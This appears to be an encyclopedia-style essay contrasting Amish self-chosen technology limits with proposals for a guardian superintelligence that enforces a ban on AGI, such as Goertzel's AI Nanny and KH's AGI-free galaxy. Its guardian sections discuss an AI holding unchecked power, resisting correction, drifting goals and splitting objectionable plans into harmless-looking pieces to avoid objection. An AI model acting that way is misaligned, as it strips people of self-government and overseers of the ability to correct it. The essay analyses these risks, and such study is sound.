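# Technology ceilings and human autonomy: limits imposed by a guardian and limits people choose

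## What a technology ceiling is

A technology ceiling is a standing limit on what the members of a society may build, own or use. Some religious communities have lived under such limits for generations. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have proposed one for all of humanity, usually to stop people from building an AI they could not control. People disagree about whether those who live under such a limit still run their own affairs.

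In the early 1900s, many Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, put telephones in their homes. In 1910, after repeated quarrels over gossip on the lines, they collectively disconnected them. Families still made calls from booths at the ends of farm lanes, sharing the cost. Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, treats the episode as part of an argument that Amish congregations were still having in 2015, by then about cell phones. Each local congregation, or church district, of about sixteen to twenty households has its own Ordnung, a mostly unwritten code of rules. Members review it twice a year, and each baptised man and woman has an equal vote.

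The other case is imaginary. The online post *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* proposes that anyone who lets an AI improve itself should guarantee every living person the option of moving to a galaxy where nobody may ever build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do more or less any intellectual work that people do). One AI would enforce the ban and do nothing else, even if the inhabitants set up a fascist state or were about to kill themselves with engineered pathogens. The writer does not expect the plan to be carried out, and proposes it mainly to make people think harder about what they would be trusting a self-improving AI to do.

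The Amish and the people in the galaxy both go without something they could otherwise have, but only the Amish can end their ban by agreeing to put the telephones back.

### Guardians and human domains

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. A guardian is a superintelligence that protects people and enforces limits on them. A human domain is a territory where people govern themselves and a guardian has promised not to interfere, apart from stated exceptions. The imaginary galaxy is a human domain with one exception.

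In the post, the most powerful AI around keeps AI out of people's lives. The reasoning is that someone in the galaxy will sooner or later try to get round the ban, and people there may grow cleverer over time, so the enforcer plausibly has to stay ahead of them forever. The research group Forethought reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Its *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) would put a guardian on every spacecraft that leaves the solar system. The guardian would enforce a short code against the worst harms, keep a decisive military and technical advantage over the settlers, and otherwise leave them alone.

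The word "guardian" has an older and broader use in political theory. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) takes it from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who used "guardianship" for the claim that people of superior knowledge should govern. A guardian in the narrower sense need not govern much. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises examples of both kinds from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. A "Benevolent Dictator" runs society under strict rules, while a "Gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to prevent a second superintelligence.

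Neither a guardian nor a human domain exists. Rost treats the superintelligent authority as a prospect and calls it an open question whether people could keep such a capable machine correctable. The evidence on the two opening cases differs greatly in quality, because anyone can ask the Amish in Pennsylvania how their rules work, while claims about guardians are hypothetical arguments.

### What does not count

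One way to distinguish a technology ceiling from a temporary pause is by what happens if nobody acts. A pause runs out and the technology goes ahead, whereas a ceiling stays until somebody lifts it. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, describes a pause. The American and Chinese governments want superintelligence but hold it back until 2040, ten years after it would otherwise have arrived. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, reserves the word "restraint" for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely. The distinction is harder to apply to very long bans. The galaxy post suggests, as a variant, a ban for 1,000 years. This is formally a pause, but it seems more sensible to call it a ceiling with an end date, since whole generations would plan their lives around it.

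Safety standards also differ from ceilings. A standard tells builders how to make a thing and lets anyone who meets it go ahead, as with the rule that cars must have brakes. But a standard that nobody can meet has the same effect as a ceiling, even if nobody decided to impose one. Maas considers a halt to AI progress until there is overwhelming evidence that someone can keep the technology under control, which would become a permanent halt if that evidence never came.

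People may also lack a technology without anyone having limited them. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and according to Maas, nobody was stopping them; they had missed an easy improvement. Maas also gives a stranger case, in which people obeyed a limit that nobody had set. The English went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

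AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a good deal from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them. The requirement that people give up a real gain also suits technology ceilings, because going without something nobody wanted isn't restraint. But requiring the harm to fall elsewhere is too narrow, because it would exclude the Amish, who gave up home telephones to protect their own community. It is also hard to judge whether people gave up a real gain in past cases. Maas warns that when a state abandons a weapon, later observers tend to assume that the weapon would never have worked.

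### Six questions to ask of any ceiling

Ceilings differ in what they cover, how wide they are, who sets them, who enforces them, how long they last, and whether people can leave. The two opening cases and Forethought's nightwatchman compare as follows.

| | Amish telephone rule | AGI-free galaxy | Nightwatchman |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Keeping a telephone in the home | Building AGI | Violating property rights, destroying the universe, creating astronomical suffering |
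| How wide is it? | The Amish of Lancaster County in 1910; practice varies by district | Everyone in one galaxy | Every settled star system |
| Who sets it? | The members | Whoever launches the AI | Open; perhaps a vote of everyone |
| Who enforces it? | The congregation | The guardian | The guardian |
| How long does it last? | Until the members change it | Forever, or 1,000 or 100 years | Open to updates; perhaps until galaxies drift out of contact |
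| Can people leave? | Yes, at a high social price | The post provides no way out | No |

A limit can apply to research, building, ownership or use. Amish limits apply mostly to ownership. A shopkeeper may rent premises with electric light but may not install it at home, and a man may hire a driver but may not buy a car. According to Nolt, this is because the Amish fear self-reliance more than they fear machines, and someone who has to borrow or hire stays dependent on other people. A limit at the earliest stage bans research itself. In the Tegmark scenario called "1984", a human surveillance state forbids certain kinds of AI research. The earlier a limit applies between idea and use, the more the enforcer has to watch. Neighbours can see a telephone wire, but Forethought thinks its nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility in a star system to catch someone preparing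 a superweapon.

The width of a limit is hard to define, because a narrow aim can have wide effects. The Gatekeeper's only goal is to prevent a rival superintelligence, yet in Conn's summary technological progress is "forever stymied" as a result. In the galaxy post, it is unclear whether the ban allows people to add electronic parts to their brains, a few at a time, until the parts do most of the thinking, or whether it allows a copy of a human mind on a computer. The writer would like very slow and careful growth in human intelligence to remain possible, but doubts that anyone could spell out such a rule in advance. The post therefore leaves the interpretation to the AI, which would in practice decide how wide the limit is.

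This is also why it helps to ask separately who sets a ceiling and who enforces it. An Amish congregation does both. Forethought would let "legitimate authorities", possibly everyone by vote, change the code, while the machines carry it out. Such a vote would have an effect only if the machines complied, and the voters could not force them to.

Leaving the Amish is harder than the table suggests. *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (Umble 2003) describes new members' promise to submit to the congregation and its Ordnung for the rest of their lives. Those who break it risk excommunication and shunning. Still, they can leave Lancaster County and live in a different society. A settler under the nightwatchman has nowhere else to go, because every probe that leaves a star system must carry a copy of the nightwatchman.

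### Between imposed and chosen

An imposed ceiling is a limit set and enforced by a power that the people under it do not control and cannot replace. A chosen restraint is a limit that a group adopts, and can change, by its own procedure. Most real limits lie somewhere between these two extremes.

If 60 percent of a country votes to ban some machine, the country has chosen the ban, but the other 40 percent live under a rule they voted against. To one of them, the ban may feel much like a decree when the police collect the machine. But she can vote against it again at the next election, which the subject of a guardian can't do. Small religious congregations also have members who disagree with their rules. Umble reports that the "telephone troubles" among the Old Order Mennonites and Amish cut some members off from their churches.

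The ceiling in the imaginary galaxy is harder to classify, because it could be close to voluntary for the founders and plainly imposed on everyone born later. The founders choose the ban more freely than most people choose their laws. Under the post's proposal, AI would influence their decision as little as possible, and ideally the question would go to each person as they were before AGI existed. But the founders cannot change the ban once they are inside, and nobody asks their children whether they accept it.

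Human rulers can also impose a ceiling. If the subjects of the "1984" state cannot remove their rulers, the state's ban on AI research belongs at the imposed end of the range, along with a guardian's.

### Three senses of autonomy

People who ask whether a ceiling is compatible with autonomy may mean any of three things by "autonomy", and a ceiling can respect one while damaging another.

The most familiar sense of autonomy is a person running their own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as living by reasons and motives that are one's own rather than the product of manipulation or other distorting forces. This differs from freedom in the everyday sense of being able to act without obstacles, because someone with few options may still act on values that are fully their own. Philosophers disagree about whether a person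 who freely and rationally chooses a life under other people's command remains autonomous. An adult who takes the Amish vow is close to a pure example of such a person. Some philosophers say she is autonomous because the choice was hers, while others say that nobody under that much constraint is autonomous, however she got there.

Autonomy can also belong to a people that governs itself. This is the word's traditional political meaning, which was in use again in the Renaissance, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. Rost, following the political theorist Andreas Follesdal, argues that communities have an interest in deciding for themselves the matters that mainly affect them, even when an outsider would govern better. A self-governing people can be hard on its own members, as the Amish sometimes are, and people in a mild colony may each run their own lives quite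 well while having no say in how the colony is governed.

That mild colony is a standard example for the third sense, non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's unchecked power, even if that power is never used. In the version in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, an empire gives its colonial subjects no political rights but mostly leaves them alone. Philosophers in the republican tradition find it absurd to call these colonists very free, or to say they might lose freedom by winning independence under a government of their own that interfered more. Both claims would follow if freedom meant only the absence of interference. For Philip Pettit, the best known of these philosophers, people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". His *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) counts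 subjection to "even a benevolent other" as domination.

A human domain looks a lot like that colony, and Rost concludes that a perfectly kind superintelligent governor would still dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. This conclusion can be disputed because republicans disagree about what makes power unchecked. Some hold that power is in check when effective rules that everyone knows reliably control it, while others hold that the people subject to it must themselves control it, directly or indirectly. A guardian that could not depart from a published code might pass the first test and fail the second. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only that code.

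### Where the views part

One view is that people should accept a ceiling enforced by a guardian, because a single rival AI or superweapon could ruin everything and human institutions are too slow or too weak to stop it. People would still arrange the rest of their lives themselves. Another view is that restraint is compatible with autonomy only when people choose it for themselves, as the Amish do, congregation by congregation. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants humanity as a whole to choose to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. A third group rejects any permanent ceiling, though it may well support a pause. Maas notes that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, have mostly held that people should build advanced AI eventually, because it could bring wealth, knowledge and help against other catastrophes.

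Some of this disagreement is about values and will not go away with better evidence, but much of it concerns four questions. The first is what makes a limit voluntary, including whether one generation's consent can bind the next. The second, which is more factual, is whether limits hold. If chosen restraint always gives way to competition, the case for a guardian gets stronger, but if it often lasts, a guardian looks like a precaution with serious drawbacks. The third is whether a society under a ceiling can go on developing or slowly stagnates. The fourth is who may set the limit and who may change it later. Forethought concedes that its proposal is a "lock-in event": a code that is too hard to revise could block moral and social progress, but if it is too easy to revise, the people it is meant to stop could rewrite it.

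## The case for a ceiling enforced by a guardian AI

The case for a guardian AI starts from the fear of a mistake that people could not undo. People who govern themselves can usually reverse a bad decision, as when voters repeal a law or a country removes a dictator. But if someone builds a superintelligence that people cannot control, and it takes over, people lose the power to reverse that decision or make any others. On this view, giving up a single technology protects self-government. Germany's constitution similarly bars any parliamentary majority from abolishing democracy.

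People might enforce a ban on AI themselves, as Germans enforce their own constitution, and would need a guardian only if they couldn't. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives several reasons to think they probably can't. As technology advances, it takes less money, education and intelligence to do a given amount of damage. He asks readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists working with terrorists, first with the tools of 2011 and then with those of a couple of decades later. Regulators, meanwhile, decide slowly and understand too little of what they regulate. One country can't solve the problem by holding back, either. If the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he expects that China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had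 suggested giving up only the dangerous parts of each technology, but Goertzel doubts that anyone could enforce such a fine distinction without a guardian.

A guardian may be the better choice even if people are fairly good at enforcing a ban. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban run by people has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. It then has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 0.01 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. A guardian that kept its goals would replace this yearly risk with one large risk at the start, that it was built wrong. With these numbers, someone who cares about the next century should prefer the guardian if it has more than a 37 percent chance of working, but for someone who cares about the next thirty years, the threshold is 74 percent. The comparison assumes that the two failures are equally bad, which seems fair, since both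 end with a superintelligence that nobody controls. It also assumes that people get no better at enforcement with practice, and Goertzel expects them to get worse at it relative to the dangers.

He describes himself as a nonconformist who hates bosses, and he calls the idea of a guardian odious. But he also finds government odious and still thinks it is necessary. Stone Age people could do without government because they were few and had few dangerous tools, and he thinks people have so far managed without a guardian for the same reason.

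### The Gatekeeper

Max Tegmark's Gatekeeper is a superintelligent AI that acts only to prevent the creation of another. Its task is narrower than that of any other guardian proposed for a whole civilisation, and it leaves people free to make their own laws and mistakes. In Conn's summary, they live among many helper robots of slightly less than human intelligence, and some people have become cyborgs. The robots are probably limited in this way because a machine as clever as a person could do AI research and so might help create a second superintelligence.

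The Gatekeeper is more appealing when compared with Tegmark's other ways of stopping superintelligence. These are a "1984" surveillance state, a return to a society without modern technology, and humanity destroying itself before anyone builds superintelligence. Someone who dislikes all three, but is convinced that superintelligence must not arise uncontrolled, has a reason to consider the Gatekeeper. It also differs from Tegmark's "Protector God", an AI that maximises human happiness through interventions so discreet that many people doubt it exists. The Gatekeeper does not aim to make people happy, and a society under it could be miserable.

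### The AI Nanny

Goertzel's guardian does much more. He imagines an AI about as far above people as people are above apes. It has access to surveillance systems online and in the physical world, and it controls a huge number of robots, along with factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in people's homes. It works from an explicit set of goals and chooses whatever actions it calculates will serve them best. Its instructions are roughly these:

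- Do not change these goals, and do not raise your own intelligence quickly.
- Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- Help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food, water and housing.
- Prevent technologies that would threaten your ability to carry out your other goals.
- Avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance.
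- Listen to thoughtful people who suggest that you have misunderstood your goals.

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. He thinks a permanent or very long limit on new technology would be undesirable, and wants the Nanny only to give people time to work out how to create something better. He admits that the 200-year figure is arbitrary.

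Goertzel returned to the idea in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), a response to the philosopher David Chalmers. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers sets out an argument that, unless something intervenes, human-level AI would lead within decades to AI smarter than people, and within further decades to AI as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse. One thing that might intervene is a "motivational defeater", meaning that the people or machines able to build a more intelligent successor decide against it. Goertzel's paper presents the Nanny as a way for people to bring this about on purpose. They would stop at AI smarter than people and use it to block the far more intelligent kind. The paper also allows for a Nanny that blocks that kind forever, which is hard to reconcile with his dislike of permanent limits.

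The Nanny would have to be in charge before any rival was strong enough to resist it. One reader of the 2011 essay commented that several human-level AIs would probably appear at around the same time, some of them warlike, and that the Nanny might not be the strongest. Goertzel only briefly describes how it would take power. Either one group would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would cooperate more closely than they do now. He expects that, once installed, it would easily spot people building a rival, and he compares it to a highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimpanzees.

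### The sealed galaxy

KH, who writes on the forum LessWrong, proposes an AGI-free galaxy in *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*. "Fooming" is slang for an AI improving itself very rapidly. Anyone who chose the galaxy would wake up on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible. Many of the people who run today's institutions might choose not to go, so someone would have to find a way for those institutions to work without them.

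Nothing from the rest of the universe could affect the galaxy, and its inhabitants probably could not see out. One way to arrange this would be to pick a place so remote that the expansion of the universe would prevent any sign of other civilisations from ever reaching it. The settlers might have to sleep for a very long time first. Outsiders could not intervene even if they thought the inhabitants were wasting a whole galaxy. The enforcer would enforce only the ban and would not otherwise intervene, even in a tyranny, because, according to KH, the mere presence of a highly capable AI, even a benign one, could disrupt how people come to value things.

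Several variants relax the terms. A person could split into two copies, one that moves and one that stays with AI. There could be many galaxies with different rules, and each person might design the starting conditions of one and invite copies of their friends. The enforcer could also provide a few services, such as preventing unwanted death, or supply textbooks and new technologies at the start. KH is wary of the services because each would change human life greatly, and people ought to think about such changes before making them.

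The request is small compared with what there is to share. KH estimates that there are about ten reachable galaxies for every person alive. Its minimum standard for a good outcome would give each person at least a thousandth of an equal share, or a hundredth of a galaxy. A hundred people could therefore pool their shares and have a galaxy to themselves.

KH opposes building the AI that would make this possible. The post advises people who are about to let an AI improve itself to stop, think more, and try to shut down the other projects as well as their own. It mainly addresses people who expect such a process to go well, including those who would let Anthropic's Claude improve itself and then rule permanently. If they are right, the AI should be able to keep one galaxy free of AI for as long as the galaxy lasts. They might object that keeping everyone else out would require too many resources,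 or that the enforcers would develop interests of their own and claim the galaxy's resources. KH replies that both objections are hard to reconcile with trusting the AI to run everything else.

This works as a test for people who want a self-improving AI to respect the humans now living. It doesn't work for someone who would accept replacing those humans with other happy beings, a view KH calls tragically wrong. Passing the test also doesn't show that anyone should want to live in the galaxy, and KH concedes that an AI able to provide it could probably offer people something better.

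KH wrote one of the most detailed descriptions of a human domain but opposes creating the guardian it would need. KH hopes instead that people will ban AI themselves, strengthen the ban whenever necessary, and slowly become much more intelligent together. KH directly rejects Goertzel's claim that people can't do the policing, and scorns the wish for a "mommy AI" to do people's thinking for them.

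### Why a narrow ban widens

A ban on superintelligence forbids a result that people could reach through many kinds of work with other purposes, including brain research. Chalmers points out that copying a brain in software by brute force could produce human-level AI without much theoretical understanding of how the mind works. He guesses that scientists will be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allows another century for whatever else in the brain matters to intelligent behaviour, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these estimates are rough, and mentions a report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that suggests decades may be enough. If Chalmers is right, a 100-year ban could mostly leave brain science alone, but a permanent one would eventually have to limit brain scanning or the computers that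 could run a scan.

Chalmers names artificial evolution and machine learning as two more routes to AI that don't require people to understand their own minds first. Both use a lot of computing power, so the simplest way to block them is to limit computers, but that would also hold back weather forecasting and drug discovery.

Gradual enhancement is even harder, because nobody has to start a forbidden project. The Gatekeeper permits cyborgs. Goertzel reports an argument from AI researcher Hugo de Garis that a grain of sand could in principle compute far more than all of humanity does now, so the human part of a human-machine mind would soon hardly matter. If that is right, a cyborg who keeps upgrading will eventually become the kind of superintelligence the Gatekeeper exists to prevent. At some point the Gatekeeper has to refuse an upgrade that differs only slightly from the last one it allowed.

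The range of banned technologies widens partly because the guardian needs to protect itself. Goertzel's Nanny must prevent technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. These could include encryption that it can't read, a robot factory that it doesn't control, or a weapon that could destroy its computers. A Gatekeeper would have similar reasons to ban such things, since it can't stop a rival after somebody has switched it off. A guardian also has reason to be cautious because, by its own standards, forbidding a harmless experiment would be a small failure, while allowing the wrong one would be a total failure. The instruction to interfere as little as necessary favors fewer bans, but it doesn't specify how much risk the guardian should accept.

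The guardian also has to stay more intelligent than the people it limits. Goertzel wants the Nanny not to raise its own intelligence quickly, while the people under it spend up to 200 years in good health doing research. Chalmers mentions that IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade. If that continued for 200 years, which is far from certain, it would add 60 points even without implants or genetic changes. The Nanny might then no longer surpass people by as much as people surpass chimpanzees, and it would have to become more intelligent or prevent people from catching up. KH's enforcer avoids this problem because it may go on growing forever.

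A more capable guardian can rely on a narrower ban because it can wait to intervene until someone has nearly built a rival. A weaker guardian has to act earlier, while the work still looks like ordinary brain research. People who want a narrow ban therefore have a reason to want an extremely powerful guardian, which would make any mistake by its makers more serious.

### Whether anyone could build a safe guardian

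Goertzel contrasts the Nanny with "Friendly AI", a term he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A Friendly AI would make itself vastly more intelligent than people and remain good for them throughout. Goertzel thinks that nobody has any idea how to build one, but that the Nanny is only a very difficult engineering project. His case depends on this difference, because if a safe Nanny is just as hard to build, anyone who can build one can build a Friendly AI instead and skip the 200 years of supervision.

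Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, shared the essay on LessWrong, where it had a cool reception. Vladimir Nesov commented that the Nanny seems even harder to build than Friendly AI. He argued that the usual reasons for thinking Friendly AI is hard apply about as strongly to the Nanny, and that its builders also have to make it carry out a specific wish. He also worried that the proposal was vague enough for many AI projects to adopt without changing what they did. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later made the milder claim that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI.

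The two sides are partly talking about different problems. One is stating goals that people would still be happy with after a powerful machine had acted on them. The other is making sure the machine keeps those goals while it rebuilds itself. Goertzel mostly has the second problem in mind when he answers the charge that the Nanny is the harder project. A machine that stays near its original level of intelligence avoids much of that second problem.

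The first problem remains, as a commenter called jimrandomh explained in Althaus's thread. He liked the idea of limiting an AI's intelligence, but only briefly, during development and testing. He argued that an AI with limited intelligence and full control of the world has most of the dangers of an unlimited one. Its goals can drift even if it never modifies itself, because the world changes and so do the categories it uses to describe the world.

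He also found gaps in the instructions. The Nanny must avoid actions that most people would oppose, but whether people object depends heavily on how someone presents an action to them. The Nanny could divide an objectionable plan into harmless-looking pieces, or do things too complicated for anyone to object to. People might also come to trust it so much that they stopped objecting at all. Because the Nanny must listen to suggestions, people could also change it for the worse. And it must block threatening technologies while preparing to hand power to a more intelligent AI, which is itself a threatening technology and would need research and prototypes.

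Goertzel grants that nobody can specify the Nanny's goals precisely, and that it might misinterpret even the instruction to consider that it has misinterpreted them. He replies that the alternatives are worse, and that people should get a feel for the machine before giving it much power. He answers only "Oops" to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake. He sees no reason for the Nanny to turn greedy, because the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power whatever their goals. Goertzel answers that this applies to machines competing with rivals of similar strength, which the Nanny would not have. But his own design has the Nanny stay in control for as long as 200 years. If it gets one of its other goals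 wrong, it could prevent people from correcting it even without being greedy.

His optimism also rested on a guess about how engineers would build advanced AI. He expected systems with explicitly written goals, and thought that turning one into a Nanny would probably not be a big problem. He conceded that it could be a more serious problem with a system modelled closely on the brain, whose designers had only a weak understanding of how it worked. Today's leading AI systems look more like this second case. They don't imitate the brain closely, but they are neural networks that learn most of their behaviour in training, and their makers only partly understand their inner workings.

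Giving a guardian a single goal may not make it easier to specify. An AI whose only goal is to prevent a second superintelligence could succeed by killing everyone able to build one. Telling it to interfere as little as necessary rules this out only if it judges interference roughly as people do. It would have to decide, for example, whether destroying a laboratory's data is a greater interference than quietly persuading a gifted teenager to study law. KH's enforcer would have to keep making judgements of this kind, and KH stresses that it would have to get things right for trillions of years.

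The critics have the better argument, although Nesov's stronger claim seems doubtful. A guardian must understand human values well enough to enforce a limit without doing harm, but an AI meant to remake the world for people's benefit must understand them much better, so the guardian may be somewhat easier to build. Goertzel's argument requires it to be much easier, and in later work with Joel Pitt he listed among the Nanny's problems that a rapidly self-improving AI might be easier to build. Nobody has built either machine, so these claims are untested, and much of the argument comes from a comment thread.

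### What people would lose under a guardian that worked

Even a guardian that worked exactly as intended would have a drawback. In the Gatekeeper's world, progress stays permanently blocked, although helper robots are everywhere. Presumably the remaining advances either need a superintelligence or come too close to creating one. The Gatekeeper could make many of them itself, but its goal gives it no reason to share them, so people might go on dying of diseases it could cure.

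Goertzel avoids this by telling the Nanny to work on disease and scarcity, and KH's list of optional services has a similar purpose. But a guardian that cures diseases and supplies housing is involved in nearly everything people do. KH suggests that AIs might protect a democratic system in the galaxy, then asks what they should do if the inhabitants want to change it. Whether the guardian gives a lot or a little, people live under a power they can't check, which republicans count as domination even if that power is kind.

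A reply to KH's post raises a different kind of loss. Its writer thinks humanity would lose its unity if people split up among a million or a billion galaxies according to exactly how much contact with AI each of them wants. The objection applies most clearly to the variant with many galaxies. The main proposal has only one, and KH wants people to move there together because they need one another's company and probably can't think or value things properly alone. Still, a woman who moved while her brother stayed behind would never hear from him again. If she split into two copies, one would stay with him, but the copy in the galaxy would miss him just as much.

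The same writer would prefer something between complete isolation and forcing everyone into a future with AI, with a buffer for people who don't want to deal with it. A buffer would let the brother write to his sister, but someone would have to check that his letters contained no designs for an AI and no persuasion written by one. The guardian would probably do the checking, so it would read people's mail as well as enforce the ban.

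## How the Amish decide which technologies to use

The Amish set their own rules limiting technology, without a guardian, so they are an obvious case for anyone who thinks a ceiling can be an exercise of self-rule. They are also the best-documented case, because researchers have spent years in their settlements asking about telephones and tractors, and a few Amish people have explained the system publicly.

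Because each church district has its own Ordnung, the rules vary widely. Nolt counted nearly 2,200 districts in 2015, and New York Magazine's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026) reports about 2,600. Amish America's *Six Examples of Amish Church Rules* (2024) mentions churches that forbid indoor plumbing and others whose members use tractors much as their neighbours use cars. The best-known rules are those of the traditionalist Old Order Amish in big settlements such as Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, and Holmes County, Ohio.

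### What the limits are for

When Nolt asked an Amish bishop in Illinois what was wrong with motor vehicles, the bishop said that people weren't designed to work twenty-four hours a day. When the horse gets tired, you have to stop. A farmer with a tractor has to decide for himself when to stop, and the Amish don't expect people to be good at making such decisions on their own.

This rests on an ideal called Gelassenheit. The early Anabaptists, the religious movement from which the Amish descend, used the word for yielding completely to the will of God. In practice, Umble explains, it means giving way to the church, to elders and parents, and to tradition. Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, a short guide to the Ordnung, acknowledges that this reduces personal choice and self-expression. The Amish reply that people without limits become arrogant and self-destructive. The sociologist Donald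 Kraybill told Michigan Public (2013) that the Amish also limit themselves because they see life on earth as part of a journey to heaven, and a pilgrim who gets too involved in the world may never arrive.

The Amish also avoid tools that would let members do without one another. An Amish publication that Nolt quotes says the car is "hardly wrong in itself" but has sent American families off in all directions to lead separate lives. The website Peaceful Societies, summarising a 2007 article by the scholar Jameson Wetmore, says buggies also make people more equal, because they all look much alike and go at 10 or 12 miles an hour, so nobody can use one to outdo the neighbours.

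Wetmore also describes technology as a fence between the Amish and outsiders. Driving a buggy shows everyone, including the driver, who is Amish and who isn't. So even if a particular car were proven to do no harm, the Amish would still have a reason to ban it.

None of this means the Amish dislike machines. Nolt opens with an Amish inventor who holds patents and runs a workshop full of the latest machining equipment but doesn't want a mobile phone. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, the media scholar Lindsay Ems calls the Amish "technology-agnostic". After three years of research among them, starting in 2012, she concluded that they care a great deal about how adopting a new device would affect the people around them, and little about how it works.

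### How a district decides

A church district usually has a bishop, two ministers and a deacon, all of them men. The district reviews its Ordnung before communion each spring and autumn, and the burden of proof is always on those who want a change. Nolt reports that the bishop can't decide for the members, but he manages the agenda of their meetings. When something new appears, he can delay a vote on it or ignore it while it spreads.

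This can give him considerable power over the pace of change. He can keep a device from his members for ten years by delaying the vote that long. If he instead ignores members who use it, half the district may own one by the time anybody raises the matter, and a ban will be much harder to pass.

Accounts differ on how much control ordinary members have. Elizabethtown College describes church leaders updating the rules, usually with members' input. Ems stresses the private conversations in which leaders find out what people think and gently steer them. An Old Order man from Lancaster County, whose talk appears in Amish America's *2013 Amish Conference* (2013), says instead that change comes from individuals with practical needs and that ministers mostly try to slow it down. He compares the church to a governor, the part that stops an engine from running too fast. New things, he says, are adopted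 gradually, often by default, with hardly any formal approval.

These accounts are compatible if the vote comes late in the process, after someone has started using a technology and the neighbours and ministers have reacted. The members then confirm what most of them already accept. Umble similarly describes a position being "grafted into the Ordnung" as consensus develops. Such a vote does little to generate new options, but it gives every member a regular occasion to object.

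The period before the vote works as an informal trial, letting the district learn from real use before it commits itself. Nolt gives the example of a district that reaffirms its ban on telephones in the home without saying how far away a shared telephone has to be. One family puts one at the end of the lane, and another puts one in a shop beside the house. After some months or years, the district may accept the nearer telephone or ask the family to move it farther away. But such a trial will mostly reveal harms that other people can see and that appear fairly soon, and it is awkward to refuse a man who has already built his business around the device.

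Districts also watch one another. The Amish have no headquarters, but according to Nolt, the wish to stay in fellowship with neighbouring congregations gives districts much of the stability that a central office would provide elsewhere. Ministers from different districts discuss the Ordnung at meetings twice a year.

Other Americans have usually owned a new device for some time before an Amish district rules on it, so members can see what it has done to nearby families. The judgement about cars and family life came from this kind of observation.

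Amish communities do change their rules. The small settlement at Stevensville, Montana, founded in 2015, is one of the few with a written Ordnung. Amish America reports that the settlement permits electricity in the home, word processors without an internet connection, and basic mobile phones for members who need them for work, but bans computers and cars. The community has already relaxed one of its original rules to allow more colourful clothes for wedding parties.

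### Rules about ownership, place and design

When the Amish may use a technology but not own it, they use it less often but still have it in an emergency. Amish America's *Do Amish use technology?* notes that families hire a car and driver for hospital trips, visits to distant relatives and large shopping trips, but the trouble and expense usually put them off going for fun. Likewise, an Amish man may be a partner in a firm that operates well outside the Ordnung if non-Amish partners hold 51 percent of it, because he has then given up control. Members of the very conservative Swartzentruber Amish in New York State won't speak into a telephone, but ask their non-Amish neighbours to make calls for them.

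Rules also depend on place. According to Nolt, the only technology in most Amish schools is a clock, a heating stove and a hand pump for water. The Amish want to keep advanced machines away from children and teach them that such machines aren't important. Rules for homes are a little less strict, but families raise children and host Sunday worship there, so they keep out radios and computers. Rules are looser still in barns and workshops, and a builder working far from home may use power tools that his church forbids to a woodworker with a shop beside his house.

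The Amish sometimes rebuild a machine that does too much so that it does less. Many workshops run their tools on compressed air from a diesel engine instead of household electricity, which would also power anything else with a plug. One minister told Wetmore that nobody Amish had yet worked out how to run a television with an air compressor. Inverters worry some Amish people, even when the purpose is to run an adding machine, because they turn battery power into ordinary household current.

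The "plain computer" is designed for office work with this thinking in mind. Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite in Lancaster County, began selling one in the mid-2000s. Old Order Mennonites are close religious relatives of the Amish and also drive buggies. The computer handles documents, spreadsheets, accounts and technical drawings, but has no internet, music or games. Every unit is the same, and the owner can't add programs. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026), Hoover explains that an ordinary computer would not do because his children would find uses for it that he didn't know about.

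He guesses that he sells about 400 a year, and says it was probably a mistake never to ask the church for permission. Some communities banned the machine because it was too much like a real computer, which he doesn't resent. More often, communities adopted it, grew dissatisfied with its limits, built their own versions and gradually began using the internet. A modified machine can lead a community to the technology it was meant to replace, and its designers can't control how a community responds.

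### The telephone, from party line to smartphone

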